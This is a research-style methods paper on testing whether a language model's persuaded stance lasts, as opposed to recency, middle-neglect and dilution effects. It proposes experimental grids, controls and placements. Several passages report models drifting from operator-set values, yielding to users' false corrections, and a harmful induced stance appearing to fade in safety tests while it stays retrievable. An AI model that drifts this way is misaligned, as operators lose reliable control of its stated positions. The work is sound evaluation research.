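# Separating lasting stance change from context-length and token-position effects in language models

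## What is measured when a model's stance is said to persist

Large language models can change their opinions within a single conversation. A model that opposes a policy in its first reply may support it after a user has argued the other side for a few turns. Researchers have measured how often this happens. They also want to know whether the change lasts, meaning that the model still gives the new answer fifty turns later, when the conversation has moved on.

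Asking a model the same question later in a conversation does not by itself show whether its stance has lasted. How strongly a passage affects the model's answer depends partly on where the passage sits in the conversation and how much other text surrounds it, and both change with every added turn.

In the basic experiment, the researcher asks the model for its stance on a contested matter. "Stance" means only the position the model states when asked, and the question used to elicit it is called the probe. The researcher then presents arguments for the opposite position (the persuasive block) and repeats the probe. If the model now states the position supported by the block, it has an induced stance. The researcher then adds several turns on unrelated topics (the filler) and repeats the probe a final time. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) run this experiment with eight unrelated exchanges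 as filler and classify the results by the three answers. If A is the original position and B is the opposite one, A-B-B counts as persisted, A-B-A as faded and A-A-A as no change.

Some studies measure a model's stance only twice. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and immediately after the models debated one another. GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, shifted on 54.7 percent of its stated beliefs after ten rounds. A stated belief here is a choice between two opposed statements or a rating from 0 to 100, and Geng and colleagues do not assume that it matches anything inside the model. They also leave open how long such shifts last.

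Research on people often uses the same design, with measurements before, after and later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. Those participants had no transcript, so the remaining effect depended on their memories, whereas a language model at its final probe receives the whole transcript again, including the arguments.

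### What carries a stance from one turn to the next

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so a persuasive block of 600 words is roughly 800 tokens. The context window is all the text a model can use when it produces a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, compares it to working memory. The window holds every earlier message from both sides, any documents, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). Many current models have room for a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

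The application sends the whole context window again at every turn. At turn 40, the model receives turn 3 again, along with everything that came after it, rather than recalling turn 3 as a person would.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Deployed models "remain largely static" (Google Research, *The sleep framework*), though experimental systems that update some of their weights while running would need separate treatment. So if a model still states an induced stance at turn 40, the cause must be text in its context window at that point. That text might be the persuasive block, the model's own replies to it, or something later that repeats the point. Removing all of that text returns the model to its fresh baseline, the answer it gives with no earlier conversation.

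The window's contents aren't always obvious. When a conversation nears the limit, an application may have the model summarise it and then replace the original with the summary, which is called compaction. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns first. Others write notes in one conversation and insert them at the start of the next, so a stance can carry over into what looks like a new chat. Many models also produce written reasoning before a reply. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning in the window by default for its newer models and removes it for most older ones. Two models can therefore show a user identical transcripts while one of them also receives several paragraphs of its own earlier reasoning in favour of the new position. A researcher using a consumer application doesn't control the exact input, and so may not know whether the arguments were still in the window at the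 final probe.

### Recency, the middle and dilution

Even when every word is still in the window, a model doesn't use all of it equally well.

The recency effect is the extra influence text has because it is close to the probe. It gives an argument that ended one turn ago an advantage over one that ended fifty turns ago. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measure this advantage as recall of material near the question minus recall of material at the opening. Large models working on natural text usually recall the recent material better, though Rizwan and colleagues also report a case among their own very small models where the opening is recalled better.

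Middle neglect, usually called "lost in the middle" in the research literature, is the weaker use of text in the middle of a long input than of text near its start or end. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the pattern to training on a mix of tasks. Some reward retrieval from far back and others reward use of the most recent text, so a model trained on both favours the two ends. There is no standard correction because the shape and severity of the bias vary with the model, the input length and the task, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out.

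Dilution is the fall in a passage's share of attention as other tokens are added. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In the standard design the weights add up to one (a later section gives the formula), so more tokens have to share the same total. If the split were even, 800 tokens of argument would get half of the attention in an input of 1,600 tokens and one percent in an input of 80,000. Real splits are far from even. Rizwan and colleagues cite a model of fifteen billion parameters that sent 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token, which usually carries no meaning. The even-split calculation therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size. From outside, developers see a general loss of accuracy and recall as inputs grow, which Anthropic calls "context rot".

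Recency depends on the number of tokens between the end of the persuasive block and the probe, middle neglect on the block's relative position in the conversation, and dilution on the total amount of text. In the basic experiment, adding filler after the arguments changes all three quantities at once. For example, a block that ends 900 tokens into a 1,000-token conversation is close to the end. Adding 800 tokens of small talk puts it at the halfway point, and adding 9,000 puts it within the first tenth. If a model favours the beginning and end of its context, its stance could seem to fade and then return only because the block's relative position passed through the middle.

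### One conversation, two mistakes

Suppose a user asks a model how far it agrees, from 0 to 100, that public libraries should charge fines for late books. The model answers 20. Over the next few turns, the user argues for fines in about 800 tokens, saying that other readers are waiting, the charge is small, and a library that dropped its fines lost part of its stock. The user asks again, and the model answers 80. The conversation then moves to a packing list for a trip to Norway and a contract of about 30,000 tokens that the user wants summarised. At the end, the user repeats the library question, and the model answers 50.

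Two researchers can look at the same number and report different things, one that half of the shift has worn off and the other that half of it has lasted, and both can be wrong.

One can test the first report by leaving out the middle probe and putting the contract before the arguments instead of after them. The rest of the text is unchanged, and the total length is nearly the same. If the final answer is now 80, the arguments did not lose force because the conversation was long. The earlier rating was lower because 30,000 tokens separated the arguments from the question. This is false decay, in which a stance seems to fade because the arguments for it are in a position where the model has trouble using them. Suppose the user had also mentioned in the same early turns that the local branch closes on Tuesdays. If the model can no longer supply that fact either, it is having trouble using those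 turns and has not reconsidered its view of library fines.

Filler can also produce false decay by making a conversation less coherent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that the carry-over from earlier turns to later ones disappears when a conversation is inconsistent. When a quarrel about fines is followed by a packing list and a contract, the change of subject may cause some of the decay that a researcher would attribute to the passage of time.

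For the second report, we return to the original order and again leave out the middle probe. Suppose the final answer is now 20, the same as the fresh baseline. Then the half of the shift that "lasted" did not come directly from the arguments. It came from the model's own "80", which the middle probe had left in the transcript and which the model partly repeated. This is one form of false persistence, and the mechanism is real. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a Yes or a No in the model's own earlier turn and then asked a different question about the same subject. The planted answer shifted the next one in all 22 of the models he tested, although nothing in the conversation had asked for consistency. A persistence experiment asks the same question twice, which is if anything more reason to expect repetition. Repeating the probe after every filler turn to get a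 finer curve makes the problem worse, because there is then always a fresh copy of the answer one turn back.

A stance can also falsely appear to persist without any repetition. If the conversation includes only the packing list, about 150 tokens, and not the contract, the model's answer of 78 makes the stance look solid. But the arguments ended only a few lines earlier, so the final probe measures little more than the second probe did.

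Real results will seldom be as clean as these invented ones. Both errors can also occur in the same conversation, as they do in the original run. Because they push the figure in opposite directions, both can be large even when it falls in the middle of the scale.

### Reports of drift and recovery

Researchers now regularly report that a model's values or character drifted during a long conversation, and sometimes that they then recovered. In one test in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a prompt at the first turn told two models either to express benevolence strongly or to reject it strongly, and the instruction was not repeated over the next 100 turns. Under both instructions, the answers moved gradually toward neutral. The value itself may have weakened, but one would expect the same pattern from any instruction that gets further back with each turn and makes up less and less of the input. The description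 of the test mentions no run in which the prompt was close to the question in an equally long conversation, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Recovery is also easy to misread. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a fluctuation around a bounded level, with reminders as one of the forces that pull a model back. But the recency effect also predicts that a reminder will work, since it puts the relevant text right beside the next question. Opening a new chat is a cruder test, because with fixed weights and an empty window the model is guaranteed to return to its fresh baseline, however firmly it held the stance before. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), which studied models that had given in to a user's false correction, describes a fresh context as a composite reset because it removes the user's pressure, the model's own commitment and the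 nearness of its last answer all at once. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the full history in place and in 42 of 46 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment came before. The history clearly affected the answers, but this comparison doesn't identify which part of it was responsible.

None of this means that reported drift is usually an artefact, and length alone does not explain some findings well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports drift away from the usual assistant character mostly in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. If only the number of turns mattered, coding conversations of the same length should have drifted too. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, did find drift there, and found that compaction does not reliably undo it, even though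 replacing the conversation with a summary removes a great deal of text. Length is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation in that case, although the summary may well carry the drifted manner forward in a few sentences.

Misjudging why a model's stance faded or persisted can lead to the wrong response. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered models toward particular values and found that effects which looked successful early on often faded or reversed within ten turns. If an operator's instruction has merely slipped too far back in the context, repeating it now and then is enough. If the model is instead returning to a leaning from training, or giving way to a user who pulls in the other direction, a reminder may work for only a turn or two. False persistence leads to wasted effort, such as retraining a model whose "changed values" would have vanished if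 one reply had been deleted. False decay is probably more dangerous for safety testing. A tester who sees a harmful induced stance fade after fifty turns may conclude that the model recovers by itself, even though the arguments are still in the context window and a user who quotes them at turn 51 puts them next to the question again.

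## Deciding which explanations the experiment must tell apart

Before running the experiment, a researcher has to decide what would count as a lasting change of stance in a model whose weights stay fixed. There are two serious answers, and they differ on whether a position effect confounds the measurement or is part of what should be measured.

### Conditioning and adoption

On the conditioning view, a model's stance is whatever its whole input makes it likely to state, and persuasion is one of many ways to change that input. Geng and colleagues similarly define a belief shift as any change in a model's answers after context is added, whether or not that context contains an argument aimed at the model. xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its political answers after just reading long texts from the opposing side.

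One version of the view treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some leaning and updates it on evidence. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes this as a reweighting of concepts that the model acquired in training. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it as an equation. Let c be a concept such as "this speaker favours library fines", c′ its opposite, and x the text in the context window. Then

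log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log odds that the model behaves in line with c. The first term on the right is the leaning from training, and the second is what the text adds. Bigelow and colleagues tested an equation of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by showing it up to 128 answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. As examples accumulated, the chance of an in-character answer rose slowly, then steeply around 50%, then levelled off.

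Because of that S-shape, how persistent a stance looks depends on the model's starting probability. A loss of 0.8 in log odds takes a model from 60 percent for fines to 40 percent, which flips its most likely answer. The same loss takes a model from 95 percent to about 89 percent, which would look like perfect persistence on a yes-or-no probe.

The equation also implies that an ideal reasoner would ignore filler. A packing list for Norway is as likely to come from someone who favours fines as from someone who opposes them, so the ratio for that text is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the stance should not move however long the list is. The order of the evidence should not matter either, if the pieces are interchangeable. But Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, found that reordering the same examples changes a language model's predictions.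 They traced the effect to positional encoding, the part of the design that represents each token's position. They still defend the Bayesian account, because the departure from it is often small. After 256 examples from a random yes-or-no source, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.020 bits per step worse than the exact Bayesian ones.

They also limit the complaint to cases where order carries no meaning, but the order of a conversation often matters. A user who argues for fines and then talks about other things for an hour may have signalled that the matter is closed, so a model that gives the old arguments less weight is not obviously making a mistake.

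A defender of the conditioning view can therefore say that position effects are part of how a model weighs text, and that the model has no separate underlying stance for them to distort. This fits the philosopher David Chalmers's account in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs, which are virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a particular conversation. If so, the transcript is part of what holds the stance, and a model rereading the arguments is rather like a person remembering them, so the rereading would not show that the stance is missing.

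On the stricter adoption view, a model has adopted a stance only if it expresses that stance across wordings and positions, beyond what access to the passage would predict. This view draws on dispositionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the theory that to believe something is to have suitable dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. A model lacks those dispositions if it supports fines when the probe echoes the user's phrasing but leaves them out when asked to draft rules for a new library. It also lacks them if it supports fines only while the arguments lie within the last 2,000 tokens.

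It is hard to decide how strict a test of adoption should be. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. In some runs they trained the model further on invented documents. In others they used a system prompt, the best of twenty that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. Both methods affected indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the trained ones mostly kept it. A stance that exists only in the context can therefore hold across varied wordings but not under pressure. If adoption required both, few in-context stances would qualify, and the definition of adoption would settle the persistence question. Also, a model pressed about oven temperatures can return to a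 true answer, which doesn't exist for library fines. Requiring a stance to hold across wordings and positions is more useful here, and resistance to counterargument should be tested in a separate experiment.

Measuring the model's internal activity does not settle which explanation is right either. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. On questions about that subject, the direction reversed and accuracy fell from 86.4 to 36.4 percent, while on general factual questions accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent. Context length alone would not readily produce such a selective change. But when the script had two copies of a model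 argue opposite sides, the internal readings alternated with the speaker, and Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role-play rather than a change of belief.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. But in a set of plainly fictional scenarios, the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always restored the model's usual identity. A persistence study can use the same sentence in a fork, a copy of the conversation that the researcher discards after one probe. Smith and colleagues think that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes in a given context, if its answers agree when the questions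 are rephrased.

Telling these explanations apart does not require a theory of machine minds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines only whether a single underlying belief state would predict a model's outputs, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. Even with this narrower question, the experiment should check whether different outputs agree. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, persuasion changed 72.7 percent of GPT-5's stated beliefs but only 43.3 percent of its choices of action.

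The conditioning view is enough to predict what a model will say at turn 50 of one particular conversation. Claiming that the model "was persuaded" or "recovered" requires the adoption view, because such claims also cover conversations arranged differently. Both views require measuring the stance at many positions. A conditioning theorist reports the stance at each position, and an adoption theorist uses the same measurements to check whether the stance stays the same across positions.

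### Why distance, length and depth move together

Let a be the number of tokens before the persuasive block, m the number in it, and d the number between its end and the probe. Leaving out the probe itself, the total length is

L = a + m + d

The distance is d. We can write depth as a / (a + d), the share of the surrounding text that comes before the block, so it runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

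Suppose m stays at 800 tokens, as in the library example. The researcher can then choose only a and d, but distance, length and depth might all affect the answer. Adding filler after the block, as in the basic experiment, raises distance and length and usually lowers depth. Holding length fixed doesn't solve the problem, because moving the block one token further from the start also moves it one token closer to the end.

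A small grid shows which comparisons are left. Each cell gives the total length and then the depth.

| | d = 0 | d = 15,000 | d = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 800; undefined | 15,800; 0 | 30,800; 0 |
| **a = 15,000** | 15,800; 1 | 30,800; 0.5 | 45,800; 0.33 |
| **a = 30,000** | 30,800; 1 | 45,800; 0.67 | 60,800; 0.5 |

The basic persistence experiment compares results along a row. In the middle row, depth, distance and length all change at every step. In the top row, the block stays at the very start, so distance and length grow while depth remains 0. If a stance fades along the top row, the cause can't be that the block has moved into the middle of the context.

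In the left-hand column, the arguments always end right before the probe, and only the amount of earlier text grows. If the stance effect shrinks down this column, the cause could be dilution but not recency, because the distance between the arguments and the probe is always 0.

Three cells each have a total length of 30,800 tokens. They run diagonally from the top right to the bottom left, and along that diagonal the block moves from the start to the middle to the end. Recency would produce a steady rise, while middle neglect would produce a dip at the centre. Detecting a dip requires at least three positions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses four. It places the same piece of evidence in slot 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a ten-slot input and fills the other slots with identical neutral padding in the same order. A model indifferent to order would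 report the same probability each time. Such designs need a lot of filler. An earlier pilot had sixteen slots, but only 14 of the 2,000 available cases had enough padding.

The remaining comparison is between the two cells with a depth of 0.5. Distance and length both grow while the block stays at the halfway point, so a difference between these cells can't be due to relative position, but it could be due to either recency or dilution.

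Even the full grid leaves one ambiguity, and more data will not remove it. Suppose the stance effect S depends on all three quantities in straight lines:

S = k + αa + δd + λL

Here k is a constant, and α, δ and λ are the effects of one extra token before the block, after the block and in the total. Replacing L with a + m + d gives

S = (k + λm) + (α + λ)a + (δ + λ)d

The data determine the two sums, α + λ and δ + λ, but no analysis can recover the three separate effects from them. For example, under a pure recency effect, the stance might lose one point for every 1,000 tokens after the block. Under a second explanation, it loses one point for every 1,000 tokens of total length but gains one for every 1,000 tokens between the start and the block. Apart from the constant, the two explanations predict the same number in every cell. Demographers face the same problem when they try to separate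 the effects of age, birth year and calendar year, since any two of these determine the third.

A researcher can resolve this by making an assumption from outside the data. If they assume that distance from the start has no effect of its own, then a decline down the left-hand column is dilution. The shape of the decline also helps if they assume an even split of attention and a linear recency effect. The block's share of attention is then m / L, which drops steeply at first and then flattens as L grows, while the recency effect falls at a constant rate. The report of the experiment should state whichever assumption they use. Varying m would give the researcher a third variable to adjust, but it would also change how much persuasion the model receives.

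### What each explanation predicts

Besides recency, middle neglect and dilution, the experiment must consider two more explanations. One is competition, in which the persuasive block loses influence because other text resembles or contradicts it. For example, a later complaint about parking fines may compete with the library arguments even in a short conversation, while 15,000 tokens of recipes may not.

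The generic effect of history is a change in the answer that almost any earlier conversation would produce, and it can be large. Jeong and colleagues included a baseline condition with no persuasive tactic. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, 51.5 percent of the baseline runs ended as "persisted", compared with 63.3 percent for a logical appeal, so the appeal accounts for only about 12 of those 63.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline figure was 86.7 percent, higher than for any of the five tactics. In *ContextEcho*, shuffled or unrelated coding sessions changed the models' manner about as much as the real session did, so the benchmark does not attribute the drift to any one session's history.

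For that reason, each cell of the grid needs a control, or neutral twin, in which neutral text of the same length and turn structure replaces the persuasive block. The stance effect in the table below is the difference between the cell and its control. Each row assumes that only one explanation is at work. The last column is for a probe that asks the model to take the earlier discussion of fines into account but doesn't repeat any of the arguments.

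| Explanation | Distance grows | Block moves, length fixed | Filler type changes, token count fixed | Probe points back to the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted stance | Effect holds | Effect holds | Effect holds, unless the filler bears on the topic | Little change |
| Recency | Effect falls | Effect rises toward the end | No change | Effect rises |
| Middle neglect | Effect falls as the block nears the middle, and may rise again past it | Effect is lowest in the middle | No change | Effect rises |
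| Dilution | Effect falls, quickly and then slowly | No change | No change | Effect rises |
| Competition | Effect falls only if the added text is a rival | Effect changes if the move alters which rival text comes last | Effect falls with similar or opposing text | Effect rises if the pointer singles out the block |
| Generic effect of history | Answers move, equally in the neutral twin | Answers may move, equally in the twin | Answers may move, equally in the twin | No rise specific to the arguments |

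The filler column is the least certain, because attention depends on the content of the filler as well as its length. 15,000 tokens of vivid dialogue may dilute attention to a passage more than the same amount of boilerplate, so a modest difference between two kinds of irrelevant filler does not refute dilution.

If the effect returns after the pointer in the last column, the arguments were still usable, so the application had not dropped them. But the pointer also prompts the model to weigh the arguments again. A model that had gone back to opposing fines might be persuaded a second time, and its answer would look the same as that of a model that had only lost track of the passage. The pointer may also hint at the answer the user wants. Running it in the neutral twin, which contained no arguments about fines, measures the effect of the hint alone.

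Of the explanations, adoption is the least well supported by its predicted result, "effect holds", because an experiment that is too easy would produce the same result. If an answer is near 100, its support can weaken without changing the score, and the distances tested may be too short for any position effect to appear. A flat result is informative only where access to the block has measurably declined. Recall of the neutral fact from the library conversation, that the branch closes on Tuesdays, can serve as a rough measure of access. Suppose correct recall drops from 100 to 60 percent across the grid. If the stance effect also drops to 60 percent of its initial size, poor access is enough to explain the decline. If the stance effect stays at 95 percent, some other text may be sustaining the stance, perhaps the model's own replies. That result would support adoption but not prove it, because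 a model may need less of a passage to keep its gist than to supply a weekday.

### Persistence in people

Research on human persuasion faced a similar problem decades earlier, and some of its designs also apply to language models. Hovland and Weiss (1951) questioned people before a message, right after it and a month later. They used four topics, each with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source, so that the peculiarities of one pairing could not determine the result. The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis calls the relation between opinion and the delay before measurement the "persistence-of-persuasion function". The function usually declines. The exception is the sleeper effect, in which a message grows more persuasive with time, and researchers have had difficulty producing it reliably.

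Modern studies add a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measures the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between people whom the chatbot tried to persuade and people who had no persuasive conversation. The 36 to 42 percent that remained after a month is a share of that difference, so an immediate effect of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. Without the control group, a month of news that moved everyone's opinion could have raised or lowered that percentage. The neutral twin serves as the control for a model, since the filler might change the model's answers whether or not it had read any arguments.

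The closest human precedent for the grid is a 1959 experiment in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell crossed the order of two messages with delay. Participants received both sides of a court case, either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinions either immediately or a week later. The later message had more influence when the messages were a week apart and the test was immediate, while the earlier message had more influence when the messages were back to back and the test came a week later. Neither message had a clear advantage in the other two combinations. Researchers who used only one of these schedules would have found recency, primacy or no clear order effect, and might have mistaken that result for a general law. Miller and Campbell also measured what participants remembered, and memory did not account for the changes in opinion.

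The design is easy to apply to a model by replacing the weeks with filler text, but the explanation for the human result doesn't carry over. The usual account is that people forget fastest soon after exposure, so a fresh message has more influence than a week-old one, while two messages of nearly the same age fade together and leave some advantage for the earlier one visible. A language model could produce the same reversal because it uses the beginning of its input well, without forgetting anything.

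Tokens are a poor measure of time in other ways too. Suppose a user argues for library fines, then repeats the question in the same conversation a month later. Unless the application has added a date, shortened the transcript or switched to another model, the model receives the same tokens as it would have after ten seconds, and the probabilities of its answers are the same. Pasting in a contract takes a second but can put 30,000 tokens between the arguments and the probe. Psychologists can vary the length of a delay at least partly independently of what happens during it, but researchers can't do this with a model because its delay consists only of the text in between.

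A researcher can insert 15,000 tokens before a finished argument and see whether the model's stance weakens. Human studies have no counterpart to this either, because researchers can't add to a participant's past once the message has arrived.

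## Varying where the persuasive turns sit

Three cells of the grid share a total length of 30,800 tokens, and comparing them is the simplest way to find out how much a stance depends on where the persuasive turns appear. The researcher uses the same conversation in all three, word for word, and moves only the persuasive turns. The dose, which is the amount of persuasive text, also stays fixed, so any change in the stance effect is due to the position of the arguments.

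### Setting up the placements

Suppose the user makes the case for library fines in four turns of 200 tokens each, counting the model's short reply to each turn. The filler is twenty exchanges of 1,500 tokens on other subjects. In five conditions, the persuasive turns stay together and come before the filler, after its fifth, tenth or fifteenth exchange, or after all of it. In a sixth, they are spread out, with four filler exchanges before the first persuasive turn, four between each turn and the next, and four after the last.

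| Placement | Filler tokens before | Filler tokens after | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Early middle | 7,500 | 22,500 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0.5 |
| Late middle | 22,500 | 7,500 | 0.75 |
| End | 30,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread out | 6,000 before the first turn | 6,000 after the last turn | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |

Three middle depths are better than one because the position where a model is weakest may not be the centre. The spread-out turns are not placed at the very start or end because many models favour text there.

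The researcher should script the model's replies inside the persuasive block. If the model writes its own, it may concede the point in one placement and object in another, which would make the persuasive content unequal. A bland reply such as "Thanks, I've read that" works in any placement. Within a topic, the filler exchanges stay in the same order so that only the block moves. The order changes from topic to topic so that the same exchange isn't always next to the probe.

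Each placement also needs its own neutral control, such as four turns of the same length on the history of the library building. The researcher asks the probe only once, at the end, and forks the conversation there to ask which day the library branch closes. The block contains that fact, so the fact's position changes with the block's.

Topics differ in how easily they move a model. In *AMEL*, a study of language models as judges, Temkit (2026) found an effect more than twice as large on items where the model was initially uncertain. If the easy topics happened to fall at the end of the conversation, the results would look like a recency effect. The best protection is to run every topic at every placement, which is possible because nothing carries over between conversations. With forty topics, this takes 480 conversations, including controls but not repeats. A researcher who can't run that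 many can assign topics to placements at random.

The system prompt always comes first, so even the "start" placement isn't quite at the start. This hardly matters with a system prompt of a hundred tokens, but one of 5,000 tokens puts the "start" block about a seventh of the way into the input.

### Reading the curve

Suppose the arguments shift the rating by 60 points when the conversation contains nothing else. This immediate shift is the uptake. In the full conversation, the arguments shift the rating by 50 points when they come at the end and 25 when they come at the start. The basic experiment would compare only 60 with 25 and report a loss of 35 points. Ten of those points are lost even when the arguments come right before the probe, so this part of the loss is associated with input length. The other 25 are lost when the same arguments move from the end to the start.

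The middle placements help explain those 25 points. A steady rise from start to end could reflect either recency or real fading, in which each later exchange weakens the stance a little, because earlier blocks have more exchanges after them. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs the recall question and the probe that points back to the block.

A dip in the middle is more informative, because gradual fading can't fully explain it. For example, the effect might be 25 points when the persuasive block is at the start, 12 in the middle and 50 at the end. The block at the start then has a larger effect than the one in the middle despite having more text after it, as middle neglect predicts.

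Arguments could also have a larger effect early in the conversation than late. The opening may influence how the model interprets what follows, or a case for library fines may seem out of place after 30,000 tokens on other topics. More varied filler would help test the second explanation.

A flat curve would support lasting stance change, but the evidence is weak unless the recall question shows that some placements were harder for the model to use than others.

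The effect of the spread-out turns can be predicted from the other five placements. If each turn contributes independently, the effect should be about the average of the curve at depths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A larger effect would suggest that later turns remind the model of earlier ones, while a smaller effect would suggest that the arguments support each other and are less persuasive when a packing list separates them. With a yes-or-no probe, averaging log odds is safer than averaging percentages, because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100.

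### Why position matters in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that causal masking and one other standard component are enough to produce a U-shaped curve before any training.

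His equations apply even to a three-token input. An untrained network spreads its attention about evenly, so after one layer the last token has drawn a third of its information from each of the three tokens. After two layers, the shares from the first, second and third tokens are 61, 28 and 11 percent. The first token's share grows because half of the second token's information already comes from the first after one layer, so the first token's information reaches the last by several routes.

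The other component is the residual connection, which carries a token's own information past each layer unchanged. If half of the information takes that route at every layer, the shares become 32, 24 and 44 percent, so both ends now have a larger share than the middle.

For long inputs, let x be a token's relative position, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence on the last token is

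ρ(x) = [ln(1/x)]^(H−1) / (H−1)!

An even split would give a density of 1 everywhere. With two layers, the density is 4.6 at 1% of the way through the sequence, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury compared the full theory with an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Turning off the model's position encoding made almost no difference.

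Position encoding can still matter after training, despite that last result. Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), rotary encoding weakens attention to distant tokens within each layer, while causal masking increases the importance of early tokens across layers, and the two effects trade off. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add residual connections as a third influence and find that the combination often produces a U-shaped position bias.

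These theories describe how much influence a position has by default. Training can strengthen or weaken that default, so models may still learn the two-ended preference from a mix of tasks. Chowdhury doesn't claim that his measure of influence predicts whether a model will retrieve a fact, or that training can't overcome the bias. In the trained version of the same small model, though, the overall U shape remained.

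In Chowdhury's test with joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, training also added sharp spikes to the model's influence curve at the joins and a smaller U within each excerpt. Turn markers in a conversation may well have a similar effect. The persuasive block should therefore move as whole turns, and an important sentence should keep its place within its turn. A researcher who pastes the block into the middle of a contract in one placement and between two turns in another changes both its position in the context and its relation to turn boundaries.

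### How much of the window is full

"Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) made the U-curve widely known and gave the effect its usual name. Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it was near the beginning or the end. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are long out of date, and the inputs had at most about 6,000 tokens. Some later studies with much longer inputs found no dip in the middle.

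Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the conflict in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and measured input length as a share of each model's window. In a typical problem, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, and the model has to answer whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They placed the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6 and 100 percent of the window.

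The dip was clearest when the input filled up to half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy for text at the start fell to or below the level for text in the middle, while accuracy for text at the end did not fall in the same way. The U-shaped curve became a slope, with accuracy higher the closer the text was to the question.

The library conversation of 30,800 tokens would almost fill a 32,000-token window, and based on these results its placement curve should be a slope. In a million-token window, it would fill about 3 percent. That is below the smallest share Veseli and colleagues tested, though nearer to the range where they found a U. Two models could therefore produce different curves from the same transcript even if they hold a stance equally firmly. A placement study should report the share of the window as well as the token count, and a comparison between models should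 ideally match both, even if that means testing several lengths.

A stance experiment can also use Veseli and colleagues' simple index of the dip. The index is the start's advantage over the middle plus the end's advantage over the middle, and it is zero unless both are positive. In the example above, with effects of 25, 12 and 50 points, the index is 13 + 38 = 51. The two advantages are worth reporting separately, because the same total could come almost entirely from one end.

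### Moving arguments instead of facts

Position might not affect an argument the same way it affects a fact. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) ran one of the closest tests. They gave models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and asked for a rating from 0 to 9. They kept the positive reviews in the same order and moved the negative one through all ten positions.

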